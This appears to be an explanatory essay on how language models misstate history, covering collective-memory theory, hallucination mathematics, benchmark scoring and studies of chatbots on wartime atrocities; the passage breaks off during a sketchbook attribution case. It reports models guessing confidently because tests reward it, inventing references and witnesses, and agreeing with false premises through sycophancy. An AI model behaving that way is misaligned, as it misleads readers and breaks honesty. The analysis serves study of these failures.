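# How AI trained on human writing can distort history and collective memory

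## What are the historical record and collective memory, and where does AI enter them?

The historical record is the body of surviving documents, images, objects and testimony from which people build accounts of the past. Collective memory is the version of the past that a group shares and treats as part of its identity. The two overlap, since groups draw on records and historians belong to groups, but they can also differ. For example, a nation may celebrate a battle as a triumph even though its own archives indicate that it went badly. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a large share of the written record that exists in digital form, and people then ask the models about the past. The answers can repeat the record's gaps and biases or add new mistakes. Readers may then repeat those answers as common knowledge, which can make them part of collective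 memory.

### Remembering in groups

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945) named collective memory and developed the first theory of it in the 1920s. Halbwachs argued that people remember using words, dates, and ideas of time and place that they get from others, and with help from companions who were there and can fill a gap. Erll (2011), in *The Invention of Cultural Memory*, a history of the field, stresses that Halbwachs saw each person's memory as a viewpoint on the group's and did not imagine a group mind separate from individuals. Since everyone belongs to several groups (a family, a church, a profession), the mixture differs from one person to the next.

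*Historical Memory and Collective Memory*, a chapter published in 1950, five years after Halbwachs died in the Buchenwald concentration camp, distinguishes remembering something from knowing about it. Halbwachs remembered Reims because he had lived there for a year. He also knew from books and hearsay that Joan of Arc had seen Charles VII crowned there, and he could easily picture the event but could not remember it. Much of what a nation "remembers" is borrowed in this way, and this is the kind of memory a chatbot can supply.

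The same chapter contrasts collective memory with history. A living group remembers what it still cares about and dwells on resemblances, so that it can recognise itself in its past. Each group therefore has its own collective memory, and these memories need not agree. Halbwachs gives the example of pilgrims to the Holy Land, who formed very different images of the events of Jesus's life from one century to another. History begins where a group's living tradition ends. Historians record changes and aim at a single account in which no fact matters more because of whose it is. This contrast is probably too sharp. As Erll points out, historians have argued since the 1970s about how far their own writing is constructed and tied to a viewpoint. The difference that remains is that a historian has to accept correction from a document that a group may prefer to ignore.

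The Egyptologist Jan Assmann, working with Aleida Assmann, later divided Halbwachs's concept of collective memory in two to deal with what happens once the witnesses are gone. Communicative memory lives in everyday talk, reaches back eighty to a hundred years, and is open to anyone's contribution. Cultural memory is the stock of texts, images and rituals that a society keeps reusing to maintain a stable picture of itself. Specialists such as priests, archivists and professors look after it. A gap between the two kinds of memory moves forward in time as generations die. A chatbot fits neither category well, because it has the informal manner of communicative memory but draws much of its material from cultural memory, and no specialist oversees what it says.

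The French historian Pierre Nora edited *Les lieux de mémoire* (1984–1992), a collection on what he called sites of memory. These are the places, people, dates, texts and symbols to which a nation ties its past, such as the Eiffel Tower, Joan of Arc, 14 July and the Marseillaise. Nora thought they matter because they replace living memory, which has faded. Something counts as a site of memory only if somebody wants to use it to remember. Critics objected that the collection came to include almost anything, and that its version of French national memory left out the colonies and the memories of immigrants.

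### How historians establish a fact

Historians start, where they can, from primary sources, which are documents or objects made at the time under study or by someone who took part in the events. They check each source's provenance, meaning its documented origin and the record of who has held it and how it has changed. A letter kept in a ministry's files since it arrived is better evidence than the same letter held by a dealer who cannot say where it came from. Historians then ask what the writer could have known and what the writer wanted others to believe.

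Historians next compare witnesses, whose independence matters more than their number. Ten chronicles that copy their story from an eleventh count as one witness. If a friend and an enemy of the king report the same detail without having read each other, that is much stronger evidence. Finally, historians cite the archive, volume and page in a footnote so that readers can check the source. The historian Marnie Hughes-Warrington describes historical claims as "partially grounded". According to *The rise of ‘artificial historians’*, the publisher's announcement of her book on AI and history, this means that they are never perfectly true, but they refer to evidence outside themselves and can be tested.

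Falsified records are far older than computers, and the most famous one shows how these checks work. The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which the emperor Constantine, early in the fourth century, supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western part of the empire. Most scholars think it was written in the eighth century. It entered collections of church law, where the genuine texts around it made it seem credible, and popes and their lawyers cited it to support claims to worldly power.

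In 1440 the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla argued that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. He pointed out that no historian of Constantine's time mentions so enormous a gift, and that emperors went on ruling in the West after it was supposedly made. He also found anachronisms in the wording. The decree refers to Roman "satraps", a title for Persian governors that a Roman emperor's decree of that date would not have used. It also ranks Constantinople among the great seats of the church before the city had that name. Valla was not neutral, since he served Alfonso of Aragon, whose claim to Naples the pope opposed. His bias mattered little, though, because anyone who knew Latin could check his argument against the text.

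The exposure came about seven hundred years after the forgery and reached a wide public only when printers published it in the sixteenth century. It also depended on the forger's poor imitation of fourth-century Latin. A forger who imitated the style better would have been harder to catch.

### How a language model comes to answer questions about the past

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, from web pages to digitised books, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, passes the error back through the model's layers, and slightly adjusts the model's numerical settings so that the correct token would have had a higher probability. After a vast number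 of repetitions, the settings form what *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes as a statistical model of the patterns in sequences of text.

To produce an answer, the model selects a likely token, adds it to the text so far, and computes the next one. After the words "Moritz Schlick was murdered in", a well-trained model will probably continue with "Vienna" or "1936", because the texts it learned from continue that way. Passages that recur very often in the training text can come out word for word, but the model does not look them up in an archive during this basic process. Training also rewards good performance on average, and Farrell and Shalizi note that this means accepting worse results in rare situations in exchange for better ones in common situations, sometimes with no signal to the user. A model may therefore be less accurate about a 1911 strike in one small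 town than about a world war, which is a much more common subject.

The developer then adjusts the model. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how tens of thousands of people rate a model's outputs, and the developer uses such ratings to push the model towards answers that raters prefer. Much of a chatbot's tone comes from this stage, as does its readiness to refuse questions or hedge on disputed ones. So after the written record has shaped the model's account of the past, the choices of the company and its raters shape it further.

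Some systems add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a chosen collection and gives the model the documents it finds along with the question, so that the model answers from them as well as from its training. Readers can then check the answer against those documents, much as they would check a footnote. Retrieval does not guarantee source fidelity, which is how accurately an answer reflects its source, because the model still writes the answer and can get the document wrong.

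### Error, framing and falsification

For two months in 2025, visitors to an exhibition in Vienna could play a time-travel game narrated by a language model. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, had instructed five models to send players back to 1936 to find out why someone killed the philosopher Moritz Schlick. They gave the models as little historical information as possible, so most of the story had to come from the models' training. In most games, the models correctly made Schlick's former student Johann Nelböck the killer. But they also included people who had died before 1936, such as the physicist Ernst Mach, and others who never existed.

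They also differed on the motive. In one game, ChatGPT stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on Nelböck. The researchers asked another model, Grok, to check the transcript for accuracy, and Grok attributed the murder to personal and psychological causes. The exercise doesn't give an error rate, because a game encourages embellishment, telling a story is a different task from reviewing one, and newer models have since replaced these. It is useful because it separates problems that call for different remedies.

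Mach's appearance in 1936 is an unintentional error, and his date of death is enough to correct it. A plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

The motive in the Schlick case is at least partly a matter of framing, the choice of emphasis and wording that can slant an account even when all its facts are correct. Two paragraphs could both mention the killer's mental state and the politics of 1930s Vienna without a false statement, yet one could make the killing seem a political murder and the other a private tragedy, depending on what came first and how much space it got. Looking up a date won't reveal this kind of slant, so a reader needs a second account for comparison.

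Suppose a person asks a model for a letter in which Nelböck confesses to a political plot, then posts it online as an archival find. The model has produced a pastiche that would be harmless in a novel. The person falsifies the record by passing off as real a letter they know is invented, just as whoever composed the Donation of Constantine did.

"Deception" most clearly fits this last case, the person with the forged letter. In the ordinary sense of the word, a deceiver believes that something is false and tries to make someone else believe it. Whether a model can do this is disputed. Farrell and Shalizi hold that existing AI has nothing that deserves to be called intentionality, and if they are right, a model that invents a witness is not lying. Some AI researchers use the word more broadly, for any system that learns to produce false beliefs in people because doing so is rewarded in training.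 For most misstatements about history, the dispute does not need to be settled, since a reader who is told that Ernst Mach was in Vienna in 1936 is misinformed either way.

The boundaries are not always clear. A student who copies an invented reference in good faith passes on an error, but starts to falsify if they discover it was invented and leave it in. A government could also have a model trained to omit a massacre, even if every sentence the model produced was accurate. Deliberately omitting an established fact counts as historical distortion, as denial and forgery do, even when it looks like framing. Revising an interpretation because of new evidence is not distortion.

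### Is AI a new kind of memory?

Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, argues that generative AI changes what memory is, not just how much of the past people can store. Photographs, diaries and recordings keep traces of what somebody lived through. Those traces decay, and a generation's living memory ends when its members die. Generative AI composes something new from the huge mass of digital traces that people leave behind, and the result may describe a past that nobody experienced.

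The University of St Andrews' *Synthetic Memory*, the abstract of a talk by Hoskins, lists three forces behind the change: machines push people out of making memory, anonymity ends, and forgetting ends. In *Memorybot*, Hoskins applies the argument to the dead, whose lives AI can regenerate past the limit that death once set. If that is right, Assmann's horizon of eighty to a hundred years for communicative memory no longer holds, because a chatbot can converse in the manner of a dead witness indefinitely. In *The Fourth Memory*, Chatonsky and Citton (2026) likewise see the automatic production of texts and images that resemble authentic documents as a new category of memory.

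Farrell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They group large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, as another way for people to use what others have already found out. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The chatbot's answer loses detail, as do market prices and national income figures. Print and television also raised reasonable fears of misinformation, and editors, peer review and libel law developed to temper the effects of print. Farrell and colleagues allow that AI's consequences might equal those of print, so they disagree with Hoskins more about the kind of change AI brings than about its size.

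The continuity view finds some support in Halbwachs's theory that a remembrance is largely "a reconstruction of the past achieved with data borrowed from the present". Groups remembered pasts that never quite existed long before computers. Textbooks were selective too. Ernest Lavisse's *Histoire de France*, which Nora's collection treats as a site of memory, structured the teaching of history in French schools.

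Matei (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Collective Remembering*, instead locates the break in the difference between generative models and search engines. A search for the First World War leads to pages with a publisher and often a date, and the reader has to judge among them. A generative model composes its own account. Matei's further claim that such systems are inherently designed to undermine any assurance of accuracy is too strong. It also relies on the idea that models are limited to a fixed snapshot of the internet, and retrieval has narrowed that difference between them and search engines.

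Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, objects to Hoskins on other grounds. Öhman argues that talk of a battleground between humans and computers treats the machine as an outsider, although its training data are the traces of past human lives. The paper concludes that AI is the past acting in the present, and warns that the past could gain too much power over the living. On this reading, a chatbot that repeats an old textbook's verdict on a colonial war gives an earlier generation's judgment more weight than the current generation's.

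These arguments are about concepts, and no measurement has shown that memory itself has changed. How AI accounts affect readers' beliefs is a separate and more testable question. The firmest difference from older media is that AI accounts leave no record readers can check. Hughes-Warrington holds that AI already generates "most of the histories made around the globe" each day, which may be true if every chatbot answer about the past counts as a history. It is easier to assess the accompanying complaint that AI systems select, weigh and interpret sources without showing how, while historians document their methods. Valla was working with a fixed text, so he could quote the same words that the popes' lawyers had quoted. A chatbot's answer may be shown only once, to one reader, and the next person who asks about Schlick's murder may be given a different motive.

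## Why do language models misstate the past?

Language models misstate the past partly because training preserves common patterns better than rare facts and loses most of the links between statements and their sources. Developers have then tended to reward models for guessing confidently rather than admitting ignorance. Contradictions in the written record and false assumptions in users' questions cause further errors.

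### What training keeps and what it loses

Each passage of the training text adjusts the same numerical settings, called weights. The weights cannot hold the training text word for word, so training is rather like saving a photograph at low quality, which keeps the outlines but blurs the fine detail. Thousands of texts give the year the First World War began, and each adjusts the weights in the same direction. A fact from a single local newspaper adjusts them only once or twice, and later passages can undo the change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts give it, while other people's birthdays may appear only once, in an obituary.

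Language models lose most links between a statement and its source during training, because tracking whether a sentence about a strike came from a union pamphlet or the employer's annual report seldom helps predict the next token. Some links survive because the texts themselves repeat them. For example, "I came, I saw, I conquered" nearly always appears close to Caesar's name. For most statements, though, the weights hold no usable record of which documents contributed or whether those documents had copied one another. Historians start from provenance, and a model that answers from training alone can give them almost none. If a user asks for a source, the model composes one the same way it composes the rest of the answer, from words that tend to go together.

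A language model that no longer has access to its sources can combine true fragments into something that no source contains. In May 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the wrong year. DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games at MIT in 2007. The universities are real and the titles would suit a computer scientist with Kalai's interests, but none of the three dissertations exists.

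The same process probably led the model to place the physicist Ernst Mach in 1936 Vienna in the time-travel game about Moritz Schlick's murder. Schlick held a university chair that had once been Mach's, and texts about Viennese philosophy constantly name the two together, so the association between them is strong. Mach died in 1916, but the model failed to apply that single fact when it was needed. A model can invent a quotation in a similar way, by joining a politician's favourite phrases to a real occasion on which the politician said something else.

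### Why pretraining produces errors

Lost detail explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it states a false one instead of producing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trace these false statements to both stages of training.

The first stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that generating true statements is in a sense harder than telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can serve as the examinee. Count it as answering "true" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and as answering "false" otherwise. If V is the number of true statements, then

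share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

The model can fail the test in two ways. It may give some false statements a probability above 1/E, which means it also generates such statements fairly often. Or it may give some true statements too little probability. The missing probability then goes to other statements, mostly false ones, because most of the other unlikely statements are false. Each kind of failure affects only half of the test, which is why the formula has a 2 in it.

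V/E is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it classifies as true and those statements' actual share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and training optimizes for such improvements.

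If an official's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for preferring one date to another, so it is wrong about half the time when tested on whether a given date is correct. Its rate of false statements is about twice its error rate on that test, so nearly every birthday it states for such people will be false.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an early answer to how often this situation will arise, using an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five of the birds in a naturalist's log belongs to a species recorded only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species not yet in the log. Similarly, the facts that appear only once in the training text help estimate how much is missing from it.

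Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of minor officials' birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that official's birthday. The "singleton rate" is 200 divided by 1,000, or 20%. A model can't work out a birthday from a person's name or post, so after pretraining alone it should get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong.

The full 2025 theorem also subtracts from this figure δ, 2/364 (about half a percentage point), and an allowance for chance of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements. With only 1,000 statements, this allowance is larger than 1, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate and the example shows only the main term. With a hundred million statements and the same singleton rate, the allowance falls to about 1.5 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove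 that a calibrated model can keep its errors close to the singleton rate, so the minimum is close to the best such a model could do.

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors and that every fact has one right answer and one way of writing it. Relaxing those assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. That assumption matters more for history, and relaxing it favours the model. Birthdays, page numbers and archive catalogue numbers come close to being random, but many historical facts constrain each other. For example, a governor can't sign a decree before taking office. A model that has learned such patterns can sometimes infer a fact that its training text barely mentioned.

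The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ because its output would not match the distribution of ordinary text. A developer can accept poor calibration after pretraining, when the aim is no longer to imitate the text.

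### Why models guess when they could decline

In the second stage, post-training, developers could train the model to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an honest refusal below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

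A test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. A model that guesses 365 people's birthdays can expect about one point, which is one more than it would get by answering "I don't know" every time. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to state guesses as facts. When Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

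They propose a penalty for wrong answers, as some school examinations have, with the penalty stated in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected gain from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering improves the model's expected score only when its confidence p exceeds the threshold t.

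At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model with 80% confidence in the year of a treaty gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by giving it. At 60% confidence, it would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline to answer. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess is again worth making.

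Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties, since a few specialist hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others. They add that developers will find it hard to agree on how cautious a model should be unless the question states the threshold. Vempala (2026), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls tests that state the threshold "open rubric" evaluations.

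The case rests mostly on incentives, and Kalai and colleagues do not test whether models trained under such scoring would guess less. They do cite evidence that the second stage changes a model's behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after OpenAI trained it further.

### How often current models guess

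The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including the humanities and social sciences. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, revised faulty ones and added others (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without web search or other tools.

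Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports higher rates for two newer OpenAI models, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

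Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates these figures by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only in part, so they are not the share of all answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so it got just under 5% of the whole test wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together, these imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones.

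A low rate also doesn't prove that a model knows much, since it could reach 0% by refusing every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

The spread from 4% to 59% suggests that guessing is partly a design choice. Rates are hard to compare between companies, because each model misses different questions and a well-informed model misses mostly hard ones, but comparisons within one company are more informative. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by four points, so the company did not have to sacrifice knowledge to reduce guessing. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

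Scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis now weights accuracy on this test at 10% of its overall index of model ability, and not guessing at 5%. The questions cover business, law, health, science and software as well as the humanities, so the rates for history alone could be higher or lower.

### Contradictory accounts in the training text

The theorem about singletons assumes a record without errors, but real records contain contradictions. If 70% of the texts on a battle give one death toll and 30% another, pretraining pushes the model towards producing each figure in about that proportion, so two users may get different answers. The weights reflect how often texts repeat a claim, but training doesn't check whether those texts are independent, so ten chronicles that copy an eleventh may count as eleven independent sources. Developers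 remove many duplicates from training text, but software that looks for matching passages can miss a story that later writers retold in their own words.

Some historical sources only seem to contradict each other. For example, Russian documents of the time date the Bolshevik seizure of power to 25 October 1917 by the Julian calendar, which is 7 November in the Gregorian calendar. A historian checks which calendar a document uses, but a model that has lost the link between a date and its document can give the Julian date as if it were Gregorian.

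Sources conflict more seriously about wars and massacres, because governments and political movements have reasons to promote rival versions. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) examined what three chatbots said in September 2023 about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. They argue that training text on such subjects probably contains contradictory interpretations, especially across languages, and that models repeat the contradictions. For example, ChatGPT said that 30,000 to 60,000 Jews were killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, although the established figure is about 33,000.

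The chatbots usually did better on Babyn Yar than on lesser-known events such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv, which fits the idea that models retain facts better when they appear often in the training text. But the study can't separate this effect from that of contradictions in the text, which the researchers did not inspect. They also did not measure how much the answers varied by chance, and newer systems have replaced all three chatbots.

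Post-training can correct some inherited falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can anticipate these errors, but they are much less likely to pay attention to a dispute over who ordered a killing in one provincial town.

### Agreement with a false premise

Sometimes the user's question contains the falsehood. Suppose someone asks why Napoleon attended the Congress of Vienna, which opened while he was in exile on Elba. The model treats the question as text to continue, and in ordinary writing a "why" question is usually followed by reasons, so a list of diplomatic motives is a likely continuation. A current model would probably correct this mistake because so many texts describe the congress. It would have far fewer texts to draw on if the question concerned a meeting of provincial officials.

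Post-training can make the problem worse. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them, training will produce a model that agrees too readily, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy.

A reader who asks a chatbot for a record that does not exist may get an invented reference, which can lead the reader to believe that an archive has suppressed the document. In its *Important notice*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns users of its archives that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. The ICRC adds that readers who can't find such a reference should not conclude that the organisation is hiding something.

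The ICRC's claim that chatbots "cannot indicate that no information exists" is too strong. When Gemini 4 Argon fails to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time. But declining a question is probably easier than noticing that it rests on a mistake, and a low rate on AA-Omniscience does not show that a model can notice such mistakes.

### What retrieval leaves in place

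Retrieval solves only part of the problem. A model that fetches an official's obituary no longer has to rely on what it retained from training. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, and it is a remedy for rare facts that appear in searchable documents.

Search works less well when it finds nothing, which will often happen with historical questions because archives have never digitised much of what they hold. The model must then decline to answer or guess, and guessing still earns a better score when answers are marked only right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues make this point about any language model, with or without search.

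Retrieval also doesn't settle which account to believe. A search can return ten pages that all depend on one unreliable book, and a model that goes with the majority will repeat the book's mistake. A false premise in the user's question can also shape the search. If a user asks for the letter in which Schlick's killer confessed to a political plot, the software will search for one and may return pages about the trial. The model can then combine details from those pages into a description of a letter that nobody wrote. Even with the right documents, it may mix their contents with associations from training or attribute a statement to the wrong document.

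Other errors come from mistakes in reasoning, which search may not fix. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, correctly found one. Writing out steps should also help with historical tasks such as converting a date between calendars or calculating the length of a reign. But it cannot recover a birthday that appears in neither the training text nor any document the model can reach.

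## How well do current models recount and read historical sources?

The best current models can read old handwriting, follow a name through scattered documents and sometimes answer a question that a specialist could not. But historians still report chatbots that name the wrong author for a well-known book, or deny in one session what they got right in another. The large tests of historical knowledge used older models, so it is hard to say how often those of late 2026 succeed or fail in these ways.

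Recounting the past from training is a different task from reading a document the user supplies. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, drew this distinction when critics attacked a historian's experiments. The critics assumed that the models were relying on their training, but the historian had given the models the original documents. A model may read an obscure merchant's ledger well even if its training data contained nothing about the merchant.

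### Early measurements

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, presented in 2024 by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, tests how well models recount history. Its questions come from Seshat, a database on past societies that scholars have been building since 2011. The test uses about 36,000 data points on some 600 societies, mostly from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A typical question asks whether a society had writing in a certain period and offers four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. "Inferred" means that there is little direct evidence but indirect evidence supports the answer, so the model needs to know how good the evidence is as well as what scholars believe.

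The correct answer is "present" for 47% of the data, so a model that always chose it would be right 47% of the time. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of right answers in each of the four categories. A model that always answers "present" scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 25%, the same as random guessing. In August 2024 the best of seven models, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46%, and the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 33.6%. Models also had difficulty without the "inferred" categories. When they chose only between present and absent, where guessing gives 50%, the best score was 63.2%, by GPT-4o.

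GPT-4-Turbo scored 49% on Latin America, 44% on Europe and 38% on Oceania. It did worse on the centuries after 1500 than on any earlier period, which is surprising if models know most about what people have written about most. Perhaps the questions on recent centuries are harder, since a state in 1700 had more institutions to ask about than a Neolithic village. No historians took the test for comparison, so we don't know how well an expert would score outside their own field. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the data points, and supervised research assistants had coded the rest.

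A 2026 audit by Makhortykh and colleagues tested chatbots on wartime atrocities in Ukraine, but its data date from September 2023. The researchers put 74 questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with a baseline from Western and Ukrainian scholarship. Even the best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate only about half the time. Bard and ChatGPT reached about 70% on general questions about the Holocaust in English, but none of ChatGPT's Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians was fully correct.

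Bard added false details when answering more than half of the questions, and some answers quoted invented witnesses. It wrote in Ukrainian that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera rejected Nazi ideas and was arrested in July 1941 for refusing to fight the Soviet Union. The Germans did detain Bandera that month, but Bard gave the wrong reason. They detained him after his followers proclaimed a Ukrainian state without German consent.

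The chatbots also differed in how often they moralised. ChatGPT added moral judgements to more than half of its English and Russian answers, for example by calling the Holocaust "one of the most horrible tragedies in the history of humankind". Bing Chat did so in only 20% to 25% of its answers. Few readers would dispute that judgement, but an atrocity described with a solemn closing paragraph can seem graver than one described only with a death toll.

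The models in both studies are several generations old, so neither study covers the chatbots people use now. Researchers could put the HiST-LLM questions to newer models, but Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the test, *HiST-LLM*, lists scores for only seven models, with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4-Turbo at the top.

### From multiple choice to open questions

GPT-4-Turbo scored 46% on HiST-LLM but had scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history that also offered four choices per question. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history tests to explain such conflicting results. Scores drop sharply when a test moves from Western to global history, when it moves from multiple choice to open answers, or when researchers remove questions that may have been in the models' training data.

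In a multiple-choice question with four names, a model only has to recognise the one that goes with the event. To answer an open question, it has to decide what matters, put it in order and support it. A model may also choose the right option just by recalling it, if the test question and its answer were in the training text.

Comparing five different tests can't fully separate these causes, because the tests also differ in difficulty. In a paper accepted in January 2026, Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond the current leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra's performance later that year is hard to reconcile with such a general conclusion.

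Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, built ProHist-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about the Chinese imperial examination, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. Six historians wrote the questions, and 400 passed review. Some test knowledge of terms or facts, such as how inspectors at the examination gate prevented cheating under the Qing dynasty. Others require an argument from evidence, or an essay that a candidate of the time could have submitted, in the proper form and without taboo characters.

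The historians also wrote a marking scheme for each question, with an average of 27 separate criteria. Skills such as reasoning from evidence carry more weight than recall, and errors and inventions lose marks:

score = (marks earned − penalties) / maximum marks

A negative result counts as zero. DeepSeek-R1, itself a language model, marked the answers. On a sample of 50, its marks correlated at 0.77 with historians' marks, where 1 would be perfect. It also marked its own answers, which came second among the 18 models, so the marking may be biased in its favour.

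With the period essays excluded, Qwen3-235B scored highest, with 28 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27, GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode 14, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 13. Gemini 3 Pro incurred penalties at a rate of 5% or less in every category, which suggests that it lost most of its marks by leaving things out rather than by making errors. Historians compiled the marking scheme from 125 reference works, so a short answer will score badly even if it is correct.

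Scores also depended on how the researchers set up the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranged from 16 to 26 across four set-ups. On average, models did worse when given retrieved documents than when told to act as a historian. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good material on ancient China in the collections that the software searched.

The models were worst at bringing together conflicting records and historians' views. Most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for this skill, and the best, GLM-4.6, met 23%. Yet nearly all of them followed the rules of classical composition almost perfectly when imitating a Qing examination candidate.

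About twenty history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The leading models were competitive with them on reasoning and the period essays, but on terms and facts they fell far behind historians with access to books. The models had no books to consult, so this last comparison partly measures access to sources. The newest models tested date from late 2025.

General tests of AI reveal little about how well models handle history. Dan Cohen, who has a doctorate in history, counted only 16 history questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, against more than 1,200 in mathematics. The most informative evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from historians who have tried them on their own research.

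### The anonymous sketchbook

Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, began wondering in 2022 who had made a sketchbook that Yale University's Beinecke Library had bought from a dealer. It depicts a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Of its 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolours, most with short captions in distinctive handwriting, but only three have dates. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes how he gave the problem to OpenAI's model before its release, as a task he thought impossible. After 22 minutes, the model named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, as the artist.

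Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model identified the author. It began with the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, who noted on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with two companions. The sketchbook has a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, at present-day Ottawa, dated 8 June. This fits Chabot's journey, but thousands of people travelled the same route in those years, so the dates only made him a good candidate.

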